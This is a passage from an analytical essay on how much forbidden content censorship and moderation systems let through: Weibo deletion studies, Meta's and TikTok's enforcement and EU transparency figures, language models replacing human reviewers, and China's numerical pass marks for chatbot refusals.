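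Censors deleted some entirely loyal posts, including one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for demolished homes. They also deleted a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds out to buy salt. But a post calling a named city government shameless and greedy stayed up. King and colleagues say they have thousands more like it, and that such posts "do not accidentally slip through a leaky or imperfect system".

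The 2014 paper also tests whether censors treated criticism of China's leader, Xi Jinping, differently from support for him. In December 2013 Xi queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and people used the story to discuss corruption, house prices and the lack of elections. Of 82,280 posts, censors removed 18% of those that criticised Xi and 14% of those that supported him, a difference within the margin of error.

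If these studies are right, the leakage rate should be measured only among posts the censors wanted to remove, which in 2011 and 2013 mostly meant posts about protests, along with pornography and criticism of the censors.

On that definition, the 80% deletion rate suggests that about 20% of opinionated posts about the three clearest events got through. The true figure may be lower. When the researchers read the surviving posts from such bursts, they found that the vast majority happened to contain the search terms but were not about the event.

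However, averaged over all collective action events in the same study, the deletion rate was 27 percentage points higher during the burst than outside it. The rate outside the burst was usually 3% to 5%, so censors deleted only about 30% of the posts in a typical burst and left about 70%. The average includes every post that matched a topic's keywords, relevant or not, and some events that hardly threatened anyone, such as a protest about ethnic stereotypes in the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*. Leakage estimates from this one study can therefore range from below 20% to 70%, depending on which posts count as forbidden.

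### Why a deletion rate is not one minus the leakage rate

It would be easy to read a deletion rate of 13% as a leakage rate of 87%. This would be correct only if every post on Chinese social media were forbidden. If s is the forbidden share of posts, L the leakage rate and v the overblocking rate, then

deletion rate = s × (1 − L) + (1 − s) × v

A deletion rate of 13% is consistent with very different censors:

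| Forbidden share of posts | Overblocking rate | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0% | 7% |
| 26% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 30% |

Observed deletion rates include not only censored posts but also posts that users removed themselves and spam that the site cleared. In *Censorship and Deletion Practices in Chinese Social Media*, Bamman, O'Connor and Smith (2012) found that more than 16% of the Weibo messages they checked had disappeared, but they couldn't tell who had deleted any particular one.

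The deletion rate is more informative for a narrow topic. In July 2011 a rumour spread that the former president Jiang Zemin had died. Of 83 messages in the sample that named Jiang on one day, 64 disappeared. The next day, 29 of 31 did. If the censors wanted all of these messages gone, leakage fell from 23% to 6% overnight. The samples are too small for the exact figures to mean much, but a fall this large suggests that the censors could have prevented much of the earlier leakage if they had made the subject a priority sooner.

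Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, used Weibo's error messages to separate some of the causes of missing posts. When a user deleted a post, Weibo's servers returned "post does not exist". For some other missing posts they returned "permission denied", which a user apparently had no way to cause. Between July and September 2012 the team collected 2.38 million posts from about 3,500 users who often wrote about sensitive subjects and whom the censors watched closely. Of these posts, 12.8% disappeared. The censors had certainly removed 4.5%, or about a third of the missing posts, while the other 8.3% were a mixture of self-deletion and censorship.

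The number of deletions researchers record also depends heavily on which users they follow. WeiboScope, a project at the University of Hong Kong, followed about 300,000 users with more than 1,000 followers each. On 20 July 2012 it recorded 54 "permission denied" deletions. Zhu and colleagues recorded 1,056 on the same day from a group about a hundredth of the size, whose members they had picked because censors had deleted their posts before. Their data are therefore useful for measuring how fast censors work, but not for estimating how much of Weibo censors remove.

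### How long a forbidden post stays up

Nearly 30% of the deletions that Zhu and colleagues tracked came within half an hour of posting, and nearly 90% came within 24 hours. Posts were most commonly deleted between five and ten minutes after they went up. A few lasted weeks before somebody found them.

About 70% of the posts that censors eventually removed would count as leaks if the deadline for removal were half an hour, and about 10% if it were a day. The full leakage rate would be higher at either deadline, because it would also include forbidden posts that censors never removed.

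Weibo's parent company, Sina, seems to have set a much tighter limit for its staff. *Challenged in China*, a report by the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes a leaked management notice requiring them to delete any "harmful" post within five minutes. Only about 5% of the deletions in Zhu and colleagues' data came within the first eight minutes. Either the company missed its own limit about 95% of the time, or the five minutes began when somebody noticed the post, which would make the limit much easier to meet. The stated tolerance was extremely strict, but Weibo clearly accepted much longer delays.

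A delay of a few hours in deleting a post can let it spread widely. On 23 July 2011, two high-speed trains collided near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Within minutes a passenger posted a plea for help on Weibo, and users shared it more than 100,000 times over the next ten hours. A censor who deleted such a post after 12 hours would pass a test with a 24-hour deadline, even though most of the post's eventual readers would already have seen it.

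### Orders that Weibo disobeyed

These studies treat censorship as a single system with a single purpose, but Miller attributes most leakage to the companies' own interests. In leaked documents from Sina Weibo, Miller found that the company disobeyed 16% of government directives, mainly because it feared losing users to its competitor Tencent if it censored more strictly.

The 16% is a share of orders, so it isn't a leakage rate for posts. An order may cover anywhere from a handful of posts to hundreds of thousands, and a company can ignore part of an order. If every order covered the same number of posts, and Weibo ignored 16% of orders entirely and missed 5% of the posts covered by the rest, the overall leakage rate would be about 20%, and about four-fifths of those leaks would be deliberate.

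A former Weibo employee gave several hundred pages of censorship logs from 2011 to 2014 to the Committee to Protect Journalists, whose report *The business of censorship* (2016) quotes them at length. In January 2013 journalists at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* protested after someone rewrote their new year editorial to praise the Communist Party. On 3 January Weibo's managers told staff to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief, but added that "ordinary negative posts do not need to be censored". The next day they told staff not to be stricter than Tencent. On 7 January they told staff to stop most posts from being shared and hide the most extreme ones, but warned "Do not overkill". Two days later a newspaper publisher threatened to resign over the affair, and managers ordered that this news "must be completely killed".

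The managers thus worried about overblocking and said so in writing. They set a different tolerance for each subject and changed it within days. They were far less relaxed about ethnic conflict. After an armed attack on a police station in Xinjiang in July 2011, they told staff in the log to censor all posts attacking the police or ethnic policy, and ended with the warning "The police are watching. Everyone, be careful."

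Weibo's censors could also limit a post without deleting it. They could stop other people from sharing it, or hide it from everyone except its author, who would not be told. CPJ found that managers preferred the mildest measure that would work. Outside researchers who check only whether a post is still online would mistake one that nobody can share for a leak, although the censors have already acted on it. Some posts that the field studies count as published may therefore have been subject to what Roberts calls friction.

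The *Southern Weekly* orders are consistent with both King and colleagues' and Miller's explanations of why some criticism survives. An alleged Central Propaganda Department directive of the same date banned reporters and editors from discussing the editorial on any public platform. Weibo's instruction to spare ordinary complaints could reflect either official policy towards ordinary users or commercial caution. Miller's result means that not every surviving post is evidence of what the state tolerates. But it doesn't overturn the experiment's finding about topics, because competition with Tencent gives Weibo no obvious reason to delete loyal posts about a riot and keep hostile posts about a tax.

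Censorship depends on who wrote a post as well as on its topic. In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) use leaked documents to argue that the party cares most about influential people outside its control. In CPJ's *Read and delete*, a former censor describes categories of Weibo users that fit this argument well. One group was verified users who often criticised the government, and a person read each of their posts immediately after publication. Another was delegates to China's annual legislative sessions, and staff had orders to leave their posts alone even when the software flagged them. A miss rate averaged over all users would hide both policies.

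### What happened to reviewers who missed posts

Weibo's reviewers worked so fast that they were bound to miss some posts. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Liu, 2026) tells the story of Eric Liu, a different Liu from the author, who joined the company's censorship office in Tianjin in 2011. Software marked highly sensitive phrases in red and blocked them automatically. It marked milder words such as "government" in orange and left a reviewer to decide what to do with the post. Each reviewer handled about 3,000 posts an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds, on shifts of 10 or 14 hours. They earned roughly as much as a local carpenter. After the Wenzhou crash, the team couldn't keep up with the posts.

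Weibo users wrote about 100 million posts a day in 2011, and the censorship department processed about 3 million a day, according to figures that CPJ collected from press reports. On those numbers, reviewers saw about 3% of posts, so the overall leakage rate depends heavily on how well the software flags forbidden posts. If the software flagged 90% of them and reviewers missed 5% of those flagged, 14.5% of forbidden posts would get through, and reviewers would never have seen more than two-thirds of those.

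The interviewee in CPJ's account, which the organisation could not verify, describes four censorship teams at Weibo and a fifth to catch what the others had missed. In the logs, managers threatened fines for sending reports to the wrong place, but the interviewee knew of nobody who had paid a fine for poor censorship. Managers also warned staff a couple of times that bad work could get Weibo closed down.

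Some misses were deliberate. Eric Liu writes that he sometimes felt so uncomfortable about a deletion that he let the post through, knowing it had crossed a red line. The interviewee in *Read and delete* helped users recover their accounts and taught them to avoid sensitive words. A filter won't let posts through for moral reasons, although an engineer who maintains it might. This gives a government a reason to prefer machines, even if they make as many accidental mistakes as people do.

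The penalties on companies were much more severe than those on their staff. The authorities shut Fanfou, the country's first microblogging site, for 16 months from 2009 after its users posted about riots in Xinjiang. In 2016 a letter calling on Xi Jinping to resign appeared on a news site called Watching News. Police arrested the entire staff and the company had to suspend its work, according to *A Silent, Silencing Industry*, the Open Technology Fund's 2025 study of the market for censorship workers. A company that fears one item could ruin it tolerates almost no leakage of that kind of item, whatever its average miss rate.

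None of the evidence on human reviewers ties such punishments to a numerical limit on misses. The Open Technology Fund reproduces job advertisements that call for "timeliness and accuracy" but don't specify how accurate a reviewer must be. Beijing's broadcasting regulator takes a similar approach to online video. Its inspection standard, 《网络视听节目服务内容和业务监督管理检查单》行政检查标准, requires sites to review comments as well as every programme before release, including videos that users upload. Inspectors ask to see the written procedure and records of its use, and order the site to fix any gaps by a deadline. A site with complete paperwork could pass that part of the inspection even if its leakage rate were high.

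*Service-Level Censorship*, by Batke and Edelson, cites an employee of a major search engine who said in 2024 that front-line reviewers inspected more than 10,000 items a day, and that the second-line reviewers who monitor their work checked around 50,000. Second-line reviewers therefore work about five times as fast. They may catch obvious mistakes, but they're unlikely to catch a subtle allusion that the first reviewer overlooked.

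The government has also looked for a way to measure leaks directly. In 2020, according to procurement records cited by Batke and Edelson, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, hired a state research institute to build a system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and test their responses in real time. This is essentially the 2014 experiment run by the state. Because the regulator would know how many forbidden posts it had planted, it could calculate a true leakage rate for each platform. If it then left a platform alone at some known rate, that would be the best available evidence of how much leakage the state tolerates in practice.

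### Language models as censors

The former censor in *Read and delete* recalls that Weibo dropped an early plan to computerise complex decisions, mainly because people were cheaper. Meanwhile, its list of sensitive words grew from 2,000 to more than 10,000. Managers were slow to remove old entries, partly to be safe. "McDonald's", which activists had used as a code word in early 2011, stayed on the list until the end of 2012. The longer list flagged more posts for reviewers to read, and the former censor thought the quality of censorship fell.

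Software has since closed some familiar gaps. As late as 2015, users who replaced a sensitive word with one that sounded the same could keep a post online three times as long, according to Batke and Edelson. By 2021 the internet companies Baidu and Tencent were checking for such substitutions. The messaging service WeChat had been inspecting images automatically since at least 2017, and these inspections also caught text that users had written over pictures. The search engine employee told an interviewer that AI now blocks a lot of material before any reviewer sees it, but that people are still needed to catch subtleties.

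Hiring data supported that view for a while. The Open Technology Fund counted more than 1.7 million job advertisements with censorship duties between 2015 and 2022, and found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis had affected recruitment. It also found no clear rise in hiring after the regulator penalised a company. But the data end in 2022, just before capable language models became widely available, and the Fund suggests that generative AI could disrupt the trade once it costs less than manual labour. A cheap model could replace reviewers who read a post every second or so for low pay.

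Commercial moderation services already divide the work between software and people, and the division affects overblocking and leakage differently. On the content moderation service of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, human reviewers by default see only what the software has flagged or blocked, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Human review*. They can therefore restore posts that were wrongly blocked, but can't catch forbidden posts that the software passed. Customers can change the setting to include passed content, which gives reviewers more to read. Although the company sells automated filters, its *Manual audio review* recommends human reviewers to audio customers who need "very high accuracy and recall", where recall is the share of forbidden items caught.

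Language models can learn to predict what censors will delete. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) trained several programs on Weibo posts labelled as censored or not, and the best was a version of BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018. Such a program also copies the censors' mistakes and, if Miller is right, their commercial leniency. A company that trained one on its own past decisions would partly automate its own tolerance, including tolerance the government never approved.

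No published field experiment has repeated the 2014 design on platforms that use language models as censors, so nobody outside those companies knows whether the models let less through than the people they assist. Talgatova's (2026) review of research on information control in autocracies lists algorithmic moderation among the changes that scholars still need to catch up with. What counts as a leak also keeps changing. In September 2025, after penalising three popular platforms, the Chinese regulator began a two-month campaign against content including "negative outlooks on life such as world-weariness" (AFP, *China says combating 'malicious' content in two-month social media crackdown*, 2025). Keyword lists are very bad at detecting world-weariness, and a tired reviewer with one second per post isn't much better. A language model could judge the tone of every post, so a government that wants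 to enforce such a rule has a strong reason to use one.

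## What platforms demand of reviewers and filters, and what they report

Chinese reviewers apparently had no numerical limit on their misses, but Facebook set an error limit for its contract moderators in the United States. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes the limit at Cognizant, an outsourcing company with an office in Phoenix, Arizona. Each moderator started with a perfect accuracy score of 100 points and risked losing the job if it fell below 95.

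The score came from audits of 50 or 60 decisions, which Facebook picked at random from the roughly 1,500 a moderator made each week. A second Cognizant employee judged the same posts, and Facebook staff checked some of the second judgements. With a sample this small, luck matters a lot. If the auditors checked 50 decisions, three disagreements put a moderator below 95. A moderator who agreed with them 95% of the time in the long run would fall short in almost half of all weeks, and one who agreed 98% of the time would fall short about one week in thirteen. People felt strongly about the scores. Fired employees regularly threatened to come back and hurt their former colleagues, and one auditor began carrying a concealed gun to work.

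Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, had about 800 moderators, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), and an accuracy target of 98%. Business Insider reported that the site never met the target consistently and usually averaged about 92%. Facebook's stated tolerance for error was therefore 2%, but it accepted about 8%, at least for a time.

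Both figures measure agreement with another person's judgement, as most accuracy figures for filters do, rather than leakage. One Phoenix moderator complained to Newton that approving even an obvious sale of cocaine would count as correct if the auditor approved it too. The score also adds leaks and wrong removals together. A moderator who reviews 1,000 posts, 200 of them forbidden, and scores 95% has made 50 errors. The leakage rate is 25% if all 50 are leaks, but zero if all 50 are wrong removals, in which case the overblocking rate is about 6%. A moderator who is afraid of one kind of error can therefore make fewer of those and more of the other without changing the score.

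### From a confidence score to a decision

Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content from Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and software made 81% of the removal decisions. These figures come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that requires platforms to publish data on their moderation.

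Meta uses three main kinds of technology. Rate limits stop accounts from posting faster than a person plausibly could. Matching software looks for copies or near-copies of material Meta has already banned. AI classifiers estimate how likely new material is to break a rule, so they can catch violations nobody has seen before.

Platforms use cut-offs to turn a classifier's estimate into a decision. For example, a platform might delete posts that are at least 95% likely to break a rule, send those between 60% and 95% to a reviewer and leave the rest alone. Meta's classifiers can also demote a post, so that fewer people see it. The company chooses which posts its reviewers see by how severe the violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A post with a 30% chance of breaking a rule and a million likely viewers may therefore come before one with a 90%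 chance and fifty viewers. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce the number of times people see harmful posts, but it means the platform tolerates many leaks that hardly anyone will see.

Before Meta launches a new classifier, the software only logs the actions it would have taken, and reviewers check the results on current posts. After launch, the company tracks how often people appeal and how often they win. Appeals come from people whose posts were removed, so they reveal wrong removals much better than leaks.

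Under the cost rule, a platform should act on weaker evidence when missing a violation would do more harm. Meta adopted a version of this policy in January 2025, but mainly by requiring stronger evidence before acting on less serious violations.

### Meta's decision to catch less

On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company would scale back its automated moderation. Meta had been removing millions of items a day, less than 1% of what people produced, and Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. The company would continue to scan for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less serious ones it would usually wait for a user to complain, and it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed anything.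 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged in a video that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

Meta said more openly than most controllers that it would accept more leaks in return for fewer wrong removals, but it did not say how many more. It relaxed some of its rules on hateful speech at the same time, so some posts that would have been leaks in 2024 were allowed in 2025.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. The previous report had said they fell by half. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, improved much less. Kaplan's estimate implies that it was 80% to 90% in late 2024, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram.

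These figures suggest that Meta made fewer mistakes largely by removing less. If the share of removals that were wrong fell from 20% to 10%, that alone would halve the number of mistakes. To reduce mistakes by 75%, Meta would also have to halve its removals. If the share was 10% throughout, removals would have to fall by 75%. This calculation is rough because it mixes American and global figures, but if it is approximately right, Meta also stopped making many correct removals.

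Prevalence should show whether people saw more forbidden material as a result. The clearest changes on Facebook were in violent and graphic content. The early figures below come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and the later ones from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Period | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
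|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to make fewer mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New reviewer training and workflows, which changed how staff labelled the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

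Prevalence roughly tripled, and the January decision does not account for all of the rise. If Meta's explanation for the third quarter is right, much of it came from reviewers recognising violations they had previously missed, which would mean that the earlier figures were too low. At the end of 2025, Meta reduced prevalence by about a fifth in one quarter by adjusting its detection software, so it could probably have prevented some of the earlier leaks.

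Most other kinds of violation changed little. Nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. These figures also call for caution, because Meta announced in March that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

Zuckerberg defended the change by saying that Meta had been censoring too much. Social Media Today commented sarcastically on how well it suited President Trump. Meta's Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, criticised the company for acting hastily and urged it to check whether less automated detection would do more harm in countries at war or in crisis. The Board is right to urge this, because a global average could stay flat while leakage rose sharply in one small country.

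The defenders have a reasonable case that wrong removals are rare. Even after the change, Meta counted more than 36.5 million of them on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. The overblocking rate was less than 0.1% of everything people produced.

By the second quarter of 2026, precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These averages hide differences between types of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If 300 million spam removals were 92% correct and 10 million violence removals only 60% correct, the overall precision would still be 91%.

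### What people win on appeal

Appeals are one of the few ways to compare human and automated decisions at the same company. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Facebook users challenged about 2.25 million removals and Meta restored about 786,000 items, or 35%. The success rate varied greatly by subject. The next table shows it alongside the share of removals made by software.

| Reason for removal | Removals by automation | Appeals that succeeded |
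|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation and nudity | 77% | 46% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

Appeals succeeded less often on the subjects where people made most of the decisions. Reviewers might make fewer wrong removals than software, but it might also be that Meta's staff are reluctant to overrule each other, or that mistakes about a nude statue are easier to recognise than mistakes about an insult. Spammers may also appeal whether or not they have a case.

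Meta also publishes an overturn rate for automation alone, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 20.6% in Spanish. These rates are all higher than the combined one, probably because the combined one also covers other kinds of action, such as those against accounts. Meta warns that some reversals aren't corrections of errors, and that it never reverses some errors.

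Leaks leave less evidence, but people who report a post can appeal if Meta leaves it up. They did so about 1.94 million times in the same period, and Meta then removed about 190,000 items, or 10%. So Meta was much more likely to admit a mistaken removal than a leak. This doesn't show that leaks were rarer, because someone whose post was deleted has a strong incentive to appeal, while someone who sees a nasty post can scroll past it.

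TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, and reinstated 8.4 million, equal to 4.8% of removals, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. It took down 93.4% of flagged videos within 24 hours. The figure for tracked deletions on Weibo in 2012 was similar, at about 90%, but the two figures describe very different material.

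Independent reviewers overrule platforms more often. The DSA lets users take disputes to bodies outside the company, and these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The cases are few, just over 1,800, and came from users who cared enough to pursue them. Some of the rulings may also be defaults, because Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user if it doesn't receive the content within 30 days, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

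### The error rates that EU law requires

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. They used to choose their own measures, but since the second half of 2025 they have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first round of these reports from eight social media companies' services. The template includes accuracy, precision and recall, and one minus recall should be the leakage rate.

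The reported recall ranges from 0.15% for user videos on YouTube to 99.96% for YouTube's advertisements. Differences this large suggest that the companies measured different things, and some arithmetic on the three figures supports this. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and s the forbidden share of the items in the test. Misses make up s × (1 − R) of all items, and wrong removals make up s × R × (1/P − 1). Together they must equal the total error, 1 − A, which gives

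s = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

| Platform | Recall | Leakage rate implied by recall | Forbidden share of the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 52% | 48% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 73% | 27% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 87% | 13% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 93% | 7% | roughly 75% |
| TikTok | 93.8% | 6.2% | 96% |
| X | 98.65% | 1.35% | 75% |
| Snapchat | 95% | 5% | over 100%, which is impossible |
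| YouTube, user videos | 0.15% | 99.85% | 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 99.96% | 0.04% | 59% |

The last column assumes that a company's three figures describe the same set of items. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set. TikTok's could only if 96% of the tested items were forbidden, so the test can hardly have been a sample of ordinary videos.

Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions as correct. The template lists these figures as recall and precision, respectively. TikTok's "recall" seems to be the percentage of violations it found that software handled without human review. Like Facebook's old 97% figure for hate speech, it leaves out violations that nobody noticed.

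The figures for Facebook and Instagram look more like genuine leakage rates, because the share of forbidden content is about what one would expect in ordinary posts. If that reading is right, Facebook's automated tools miss about half of all violations and Instagram's about a quarter. The platforms as a whole would miss less, since reviewers catch some of what the software misses. Facebook's 96% precision and 52% recall are also what a filter with a high confidence threshold should produce. The figures don't show that Facebook is laxer than TikTok, because Facebook may have answered a harder question.

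TikTok's earlier reports show how much the choice of measure matters. TikTok (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. The harmonised report for the second half gave 91.8% for automated moderation. The tenfold difference in error rate is far more likely to come from a change of definition than from a real decline in accuracy.

YouTube's near-zero recall is also hard to take literally, since the company reported about 30 million actions against user content in the EU in the same half-year. Its better-known measure is the *violative view rate*, its name for prevalence by views, which it put at 0.16% to 0.18% when it introduced the measure in 2021. A change in the rules can move this figure even if the filters stay the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling slightly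 raised the rate in early 2025, because videos that had been allowed became violations.

Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision, which allows a basic check on their totals. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube listed about 175 times as many actions taken on its own initiative against user content in its summary report as in its individual records. TikTok counted 259 million actions in one and 169 million in the other. The researchers suspect that separate teams inside the companies prepare the two sets of data.

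Even if its records were perfect, the company would still write the rules, choose the sample and employ the people who label it. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may label the same item and a third may settle disagreements. This reduces careless errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that all three learned in the same training. Some material has no published rate. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation like those it gives for bullying.

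Outsiders can sometimes sample posts themselves, which gives estimates that don't depend on the platform's judgement of its own work. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the authors independently labelled posts from Bluesky, a social network that moderates with a mixture of people and AI. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. Of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, they judged 83.7% unsafe, a precision not far below Meta's. The 2.7% is much higher than any of Meta's prevalence figures, but it is a share of posts instead of views and covers every kind of harm together.

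### Language models and the reviewers they replace

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models that can process video, images and text with professional reviewers on brand safety, the task of keeping advertisements away from unsuitable material. The reviewers were more accurate overall, especially where a decision depended on context. Google's Gemini models tended to catch more unsuitable material, while OpenAI's GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms. A company could therefore change its leakage rate by switching suppliers, even if it never discussed how much leakage it wanted.

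The models in that study are now old, but newer small models also differ in which errors they make. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini failed to flag nearly a fifth of harmful content, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model, tended to flag everything. A platform might run cheap models like these on billions of posts, but the best models would probably do better.

*Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) reports that in Meta's own tests, its new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. In a November statement, Meta reported smaller average gains, with AI making 13% fewer mistakes than people and finding 10% more violations.

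How much leakage that 10% would prevent depends on what share of violations the reviewers caught, which Meta didn't report. If they caught 80 of every 100, the AI would catch 88, and leakage would fall from 20% to 12%. If they caught only 50, the AI would catch 55, and leakage would fall from 50% to 45%.

The company has said it will let AI take the lead only where the technology "has consistently performed better than our existing systems" in all of its tests. On paper this is stricter than the cost rule, under which an equally accurate but cheaper system would already be worth adopting. But it doesn't limit leakage, because where the existing reviewers and software miss half of all violations, a system that misses 45% could pass. Meta also keeps people in charge of some important decisions, including final appeals by users whose accounts it has disabled.

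Platforms are already well into replacing reviewers with AI. AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. That headline slightly overstates the plan. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, describes the goal as moving more than 90% of the review work for certain content formats to AI by the end of the year. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in its August 2026 report, 41% fewer than in October 2024. Software made 94.1% of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of the year.

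Some Meta employees say that the change has gone badly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises what several of them told the Guardian in November. They described "skeleton teams", some reduced to half their former size. They also said the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to get a mistake corrected. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs have reason to judge the AI harshly, and Meta has reason to present its savings as improvements. Both accounts could also be true if the AI does better on the average post but worse on difficult ones in smaller languages.

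The employees complained mostly about wrong removals, not leaks. One argued that automated systems can make mistakes on a greater scale than people because they work faster, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Something similar happened in late 2025, when a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief period.

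## China's numerical pass marks for chatbots

China has set a maximum error rate for chatbots. EU law makes the largest platforms report how often their moderation software is wrong, but sets no limit. China's limit is in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with universities and government institutes, so the drafters included companies that are tested under it.

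The standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", and they include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 range from copyright infringement to unreliable medical information. The *qualified rate* is the share of sampled content that contains none of the 31 risks.

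| What the standard limits | Pass mark | Smallest sample | Where the mark appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output free of the 31 risks | at least 90% | 1,000 questions | Main text |
| Refusals of questions the model must refuse | at least 95% | 300 questions | Reference appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model must answer | at most 5% | 300 questions | Reference appendix |
| Illegal or unhealthy content in any one source of training data | at most 5% | not specified | Main text |
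| Training data free of the listed risks | at least 96% by hand, 98% by software | 4,000 items by hand, 10% of the data by software | Reference appendix |

The main text gives no number for refusals. It says a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. Read literally, this allows no wrongful answers and no wrongful refusals. The appendix, labelled "for reference", turns this requirement into a test that a model can pass despite making some errors of both kinds.

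TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the forerunner, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, in 2024. That document has the same marks but puts all of them in the main body. Its successor puts the refusal marks in an appendix, which formally weakens them somewhat. The change may matter little in practice, because an assessor who follows the appendix must still judge a model non-compliant if it refuses only 94% of forbidden questions.

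### What the marks have to do with registration

The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But rules from 2023 require a company to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch if the chatbot could influence public opinion. Under the 2024 document, companies were to assess themselves against its tests and submit the report when they registered. Supporting registration is also a stated purpose of the 2025 standard. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), China usually keeps its regulations general and uses technical standards to provide the definitions and the ways to comply.

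Under the 2024 document, a company could run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Its legal representative had to sign the report, as did the managers in charge of the safety assessment and the legal review. A company that failed an item could say so if it explained what it had done and how it planned to meet the requirement. The overall verdict would then be that the service met the requirements "in part". The document doesn't state whether the regulator would register such a service.

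Scholars disagree about how hard registration is. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now merely file their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. Colville, Yang and colleagues lean towards Sheehan's view in *Guided Intelligence*. They write that the regulator's staff reportedly test models extensively themselves, and that outsiders don't know the exact criteria. If so, a company could pass the published test and still fail the regulator's own test.

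### Who writes the questions

Before the test, the company builds three banks of questions. One has at least 2,000 questions for testing output, another at least 500 that the model must refuse, and the last at least 500 that it must answer. The company has to update all three every month. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates every week.

A model must answer questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups, image and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so one that refused to discuss politics at all would fail. It has to distinguish permissible questions about the political system from forbidden ones, which is much harder than spotting a keyword.

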